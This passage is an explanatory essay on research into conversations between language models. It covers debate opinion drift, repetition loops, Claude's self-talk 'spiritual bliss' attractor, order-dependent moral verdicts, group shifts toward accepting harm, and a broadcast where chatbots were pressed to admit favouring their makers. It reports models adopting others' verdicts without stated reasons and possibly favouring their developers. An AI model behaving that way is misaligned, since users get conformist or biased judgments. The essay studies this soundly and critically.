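Opinions followed a different pattern. After every turn, each agent rated its agreement with six statements about the topic from 1 to 5. Gemini, GPT and Qwen tended to drift toward the middle whichever side they were assigned. GPT agents assigned to oppose a proposal sometimes came to favor it, while Grok remained strongly supportive throughout. When agents had no assigned side, each model settled at its own level, with Grok in favor and Claude Haiku slightly against. Their opinions did not become steadily more extreme.

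Two agents can therefore sound alike and still disagree, as happened in some of Grok's debates, so someone reading a long exchange between models should not mistake a shared tone for agreement. If the tone depends on which model has the stronger habits, replacing one participant may change the conversation more than rewording the question.

### Two models repeating each other

*Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact in a Multi-Agentic Setup* (Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues, December 2025) describes a simpler setup in which two models, Mistral Nemo Base 2407 and Llama 2 13B, lost the topic altogether. The researchers gave Mistral an opening sentence from a novel, a news report or another source, then passed text back and forth between the models for 25 turns, with one output from each model per turn.

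Of 50 conversations, 35 fell into repetitive loops, which usually lasted until the end. One began with train stations at night, moved to coffee shops, and ended with a list of sentences about liking to go to the local grocery store, pharmacy, post office and library. The other 15 avoided loops, but some moved far from the opening topic or switched to computer code.

This setup made loops likely. Both were base models, which are trained to continue text but not to act as chat assistants. Each saw only the other's latest output, at most 50 tokens, with no instructions and no record of earlier turns. If that output was a list of similar sentences, the most natural continuation was another similar sentence. A chat assistant that sees the whole conversation has much more context to draw on.

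The test shows that a partner from a different developer doesn't guarantee new material. To find out whether the partner delayed the loops or caused them, Maiti and colleagues would also have to let each model continue its own text for 50 steps.

### Claude in conversation with itself

Chat assistants can also get stuck, in a more elaborate way. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's testing, describes conversations between two copies of the model that were told little more than that they could do as they liked.

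In 90% to 100% of these conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness and their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely and moved on to spiritual or poetic language. By turn 30, most were writing about cosmic unity, often using Sanskrit words, strings of emoji or blank messages. Across 200 conversations, the word "consciousness" appeared an average of 96 times per transcript, and one transcript contained 2,725 spiral emoji. Anthropic calls this the "spiritual bliss" attractor and says it did not train the model to behave this way.

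The essay *The Claude Bliss Attractor*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, suggests that training Claude to be kind, curious and open-minded may have given it the manner of someone who is "kind of a hippie" and likes to talk about consciousness. The tendency is too weak to notice in an ordinary answer, but when two copies talk, each responds to text that already shows it and takes it a little further.

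A small tendency can grow quickly under these conditions. Suppose spiritual language makes up 1% of the first message and its share grows by 15% with every turn. After 7 turns it is under 3%, but after 30 turns it is 1% × 1.15³⁰, or about 66%. The essay compares this to asking an image generator to reproduce its own picture hundreds of times, until small distortions dominate the image.

The blog presents this as "just a theory". A reader on Astral Codex Ten objected that Claude must have countless slight biases, so the theory doesn't explain why this one dominates. One suggested answer was that two AI assistants with no task have little to talk about except being AI assistants. That fits the open-ended conversations, but Anthropic found the same pattern within 50 turns in about 13% of automated safety tests, where the model had a task or a role. In the debates run by Ko and Geiping, the agents'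 opinions did not become more and more extreme, which is a reason not to apply the theory to everything a model tends to do.

Later Claude models get stuck in other ways, according to *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a secondhand summary of Anthropic's more recent tests. The bliss ending occurred in 32% of conversations between copies of Opus 4.1 and disappeared in versions 4.5 and above. Instead, about 60% of conversations between copies of Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 or Haiku 4.5 shrank to single emoji. With Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, 55% ended in a coherent but circular discussion of why the two copies couldn't stop. Haiku 4.5 most often talked about the conversation itself, a habit that Ko and Geiping found it passed on to its partners.

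So a new version of a model may no longer reach a particular ending but still tend to get stuck. Letting the agents end the conversation seems to help. When Anthropic gave the copies of Opus 4 this option, they used it after about seven turns, usually before the spiritual stage. A fixed number of turns or a concrete task is a simple precaution when two models are meant to develop ideas together.

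### Who was to blame?

Moral dilemmas give the models a definite verdict to reach, which makes changes of mind easier to count. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, used the 1,000 posts that most divided readers of a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash debated the posts in pairs for up to four rounds. Each model could blame the writer, the other side, both or neither, or ask for more information.

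In the main test, both models answered at the same time and then read each other's verdicts and explanations. The debate ended as soon as they agreed.

| Pair | Disagreed at first | Changed their verdict | Never agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT and Claude | 33.9% | GPT 3.1%, Claude 28.2% | 9.4% |
| GPT and Gemini | 46.4% | GPT 0.6%, Gemini 41.2% | 17.4% |
| Claude and Gemini | 47.0% | Claude 34.1%, Gemini 33.3% | 11.5% |

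The percentages are shares of all 1,000 dilemmas, but a model could change its verdict only after a disagreement, so they understate how often some models gave in. Gemini changed its verdict in about 89% of its disagreements with GPT, and GPT in about 1%. Some of these changes might also have happened if the model had reconsidered alone, since GPT-4o often changed its answers that way in the exam-question tests by Hao and colleagues.

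Speaking order strongly affected how often the models agreed. When they took turns within a round, with the second model reading the first's verdict before giving its own, GPT went from the model least likely to change its verdict to the one most likely to adopt the other's. GPT agreed at once in nearly 90% of dilemmas when Claude spoke first, while Claude agreed at once in only 40% when GPT spoke first. The two had agreed on 66% when they answered separately.

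Sachdeva and van Nuenen estimate that an earlier speaker's verdict in the same round multiplies the odds of GPT giving that verdict by 9.2, which would raise a 50% chance to about 90%. The factor is 5.2 for Gemini and 1.03 for Claude, which is almost no effect. GPT's own verdict from the previous round multiplies the odds of GPT giving it again by 8.3. So GPT tended to keep a verdict once it had given one, but readily adopted another speaker's if it had not. A developer who tested GPT only in simultaneous debates would wrongly conclude that it was hard to influence.

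When all three models spoke in turn, they agreed on almost every dilemma, even though Sachdeva and van Nuenen had chosen the dilemmas because people disagreed about them. When GPT spoke first and Claude last, the group took the writer's side more than 70% of the time. That effect disappeared when Claude spoke second. A user who saw only a unanimous verdict would not know that the order of speakers had affected it.

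Changing the instructions did little to help the models agree. When the prompt gave reaching consensus the same weight as finding the right verdict, all three changed their verdicts more often but did not agree more often. Llama 3.1 8B changed its verdict in 45% of dilemmas, more than any other model, and still failed to reach agreement about twice as often as the larger Llama 3.1 70B. Each experiment ran only once. The models are also old and do not reason at length before answering, so newer ones may behave differently.

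### Groups that accept more harm

Discussion can also move a whole group in one direction. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues tested this in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025), using classic dilemmas about harming one person to help many. Earlier experiments found that groups of people accept such harm more readily than individuals.

Six models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B, each first rated alone how acceptable an action in a moral dilemma was, from 1 to 7. Then two or three copies of the same model discussed the dilemma for six rounds to try to reach a shared judgment, and each gave a final rating in private. Discussion multiplied the odds of a higher rating by about 1.8 when the harm was direct, as in pushing someone to their death to save five others. It had no significant effect when the harm was indirect, as in flipping a switch.

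All six models shifted in the same direction on the direct dilemmas. Gemma 3 shifted the most, with its odds of a higher rating rising about fivefold, and GPT-4.1 shifted significantly only in groups of three. A vote among separate copies probably would not produce such a shift, because it would reflect the copies' individual judgments.

However, the single models did not get six rounds to reconsider alone, so the experiment doesn't show that the exchange was responsible.

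Keshmirian and colleagues also tried to explain the shift. Previous research found that people in groups pay more attention to consequences. For models, they suggest that some groups become more impartial, giving equal weight to strangers and friends, and others become less concerned about breaking moral rules. Their published results on impartiality are inconsistent. They report that it rose in groups overall, but their figures for individual models show a decline in five of the six, significant in three. Acceptance of directly harming someone rose significantly in five of the six, so less concern about breaking moral rules is the better supported explanation.

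No experiment can determine whether the groups or the single models judged these dilemmas correctly. But a hospital that tested the moral judgment of one copy and then consulted a panel of copies could get recommendations it would not have expected from the test.

### Three chatbots on a live panel

In September 2026, the journalist Zev Shalev interviewed Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini together on a live show. By his account in *THREE AIs ADMIT ON AIR THEY PROTECT THEIR MAKERS* (Shalev, 2026), all three conceded within twenty minutes that they tend to favor the companies that built them.

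The quotes are weaker than the headline. Claude said it sometimes protects its own interests, and that listeners were entitled to ask whether its caution came from loyalty to Anthropic. After Shalev called one of its answers corporate, ChatGPT called the answer "a dodge in effect" but said it could not establish a motive. Gemini said Google's guardrails make it more cautious, which is not the same as favoring Google.

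Even if all three had confessed plainly, their confessions would not have been independent. The models were reading the same transcript, so each could see any concession made before it spoke. The same host put the same accusation to each of them and pressed when an answer seemed evasive. Their developers have also trained all of them to be agreeable, probably on many of the same articles about corporate bias. The models have no reliable way of observing their own biases, and Claude said on the show that it sounds about the same when it is certain as when it is guessing.

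Suppose a model pressed in this way would admit to bias 90% of the time if it was biased and 80% if it was not. An admission then multiplies the odds of bias by only 0.9/0.8, or 1.125. Three independent admissions would raise a 50% probability of bias to about 59%, but three that copied one another would raise it to only about 53%.

The models may well favor their makers, but interviewing them is a poor way to find out. A better test would be to ask each model, in separate sessions, to assess the same conduct by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with only the company's name changed. If a model judged its own maker more leniently, that would show a bias whether or not the model reported one.

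### Judging an answer nobody can check

Even without an agreed answer, people can judge a discussion by the range of considerations it covers, its consistency, and whether agents change their positions for stated reasons. Suppose a woman refuses to lend her brother money for his wedding. Agent A blames the brother, because he never repaid an earlier loan. Agent B blames both of them, because she announced her refusal in front of the whole family.

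A good discussion should bring up both the unpaid loan and the public refusal. The fair comparison is again with a single model that has the same budget and is told to look at the quarrel from several sides. Counting the considerations raised is only a start, because a model can pad a list with irrelevant ones.

Sachdeva and van Nuenen had a model label the values in each explanation, such as honesty or personal autonomy. They measured the similarity of two explanations by dividing the number of values that appear in both by the number that appear in either. If one explanation appeals to honesty, fairness and personal boundaries, and the other to honesty, empathy and family duty, they share one value out of five, so the similarity is 0.2. If both end up appealing only to honesty, fairness and empathy, the similarity rises to 1, but the total number of values falls from five to three.

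In debates that moved from disagreement to agreement, similarity rose by 30% to 60%, compared with 6% to 17% when the models never agreed. The models may have persuaded each other, or they may have dropped whatever they didn't share. The labels are also uncertain, because the labelling model's choices had a similarity of only 0.53 with a human judge's.

Consistency is easier to test. A group can answer the same question again with the speakers in a different order, the wording changed or the names swapped. If the verdict depends on who spoke first, it is a poor guide to who was to blame. But a verdict may also stay the same because the models don't respond to each other's arguments or are stuck in a loop. GPT changed its verdict in only six of the 1,000 dilemmas it debated with Gemini.

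An agent's reason for changing its mind therefore matters too. If A comes to blame both siblings because it had overlooked the public refusal, and explains why the unpaid loan doesn't excuse that, a reader can follow the change and disagree with it. The reader learns nothing about the quarrel if A only praises B's point as thoughtful and adopts its verdict. This matters more here than on exam questions, where an agent that gives in without stating a reason may still end up with the correct answer.

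A model's stated reasons can still mislead, because it may adopt a verdict first and then write a justification. After changing their verdicts, Claude and Gemini often took up values that GPT had raised, such as personal autonomy, but they may have done so only to justify the new verdict. An experimenter could test this by keeping model B's verdict the same and replacing its argument with a weak one. If model A switched just as often, B's original argument did not cause the switches.

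*Beyond Sycophancy* uses prompts that state which answer a model gave earlier to a dilemma about scarce hospital beds, request a justification, and then present an objection. An experimenter can use such prompts for a related check of whether a model defends an answer merely because the prompt attributes it to the model. If it does, standing firm is no better evidence of good judgment than giving in.

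Agreement among models should count for little on questions that have no accepted answer. When thoughtful people disagree about how to judge a quarrel, a group of models that reports two verdicts, with the best reason for each, may be more useful than a group that has reached a single verdict by talking until its members agreed.
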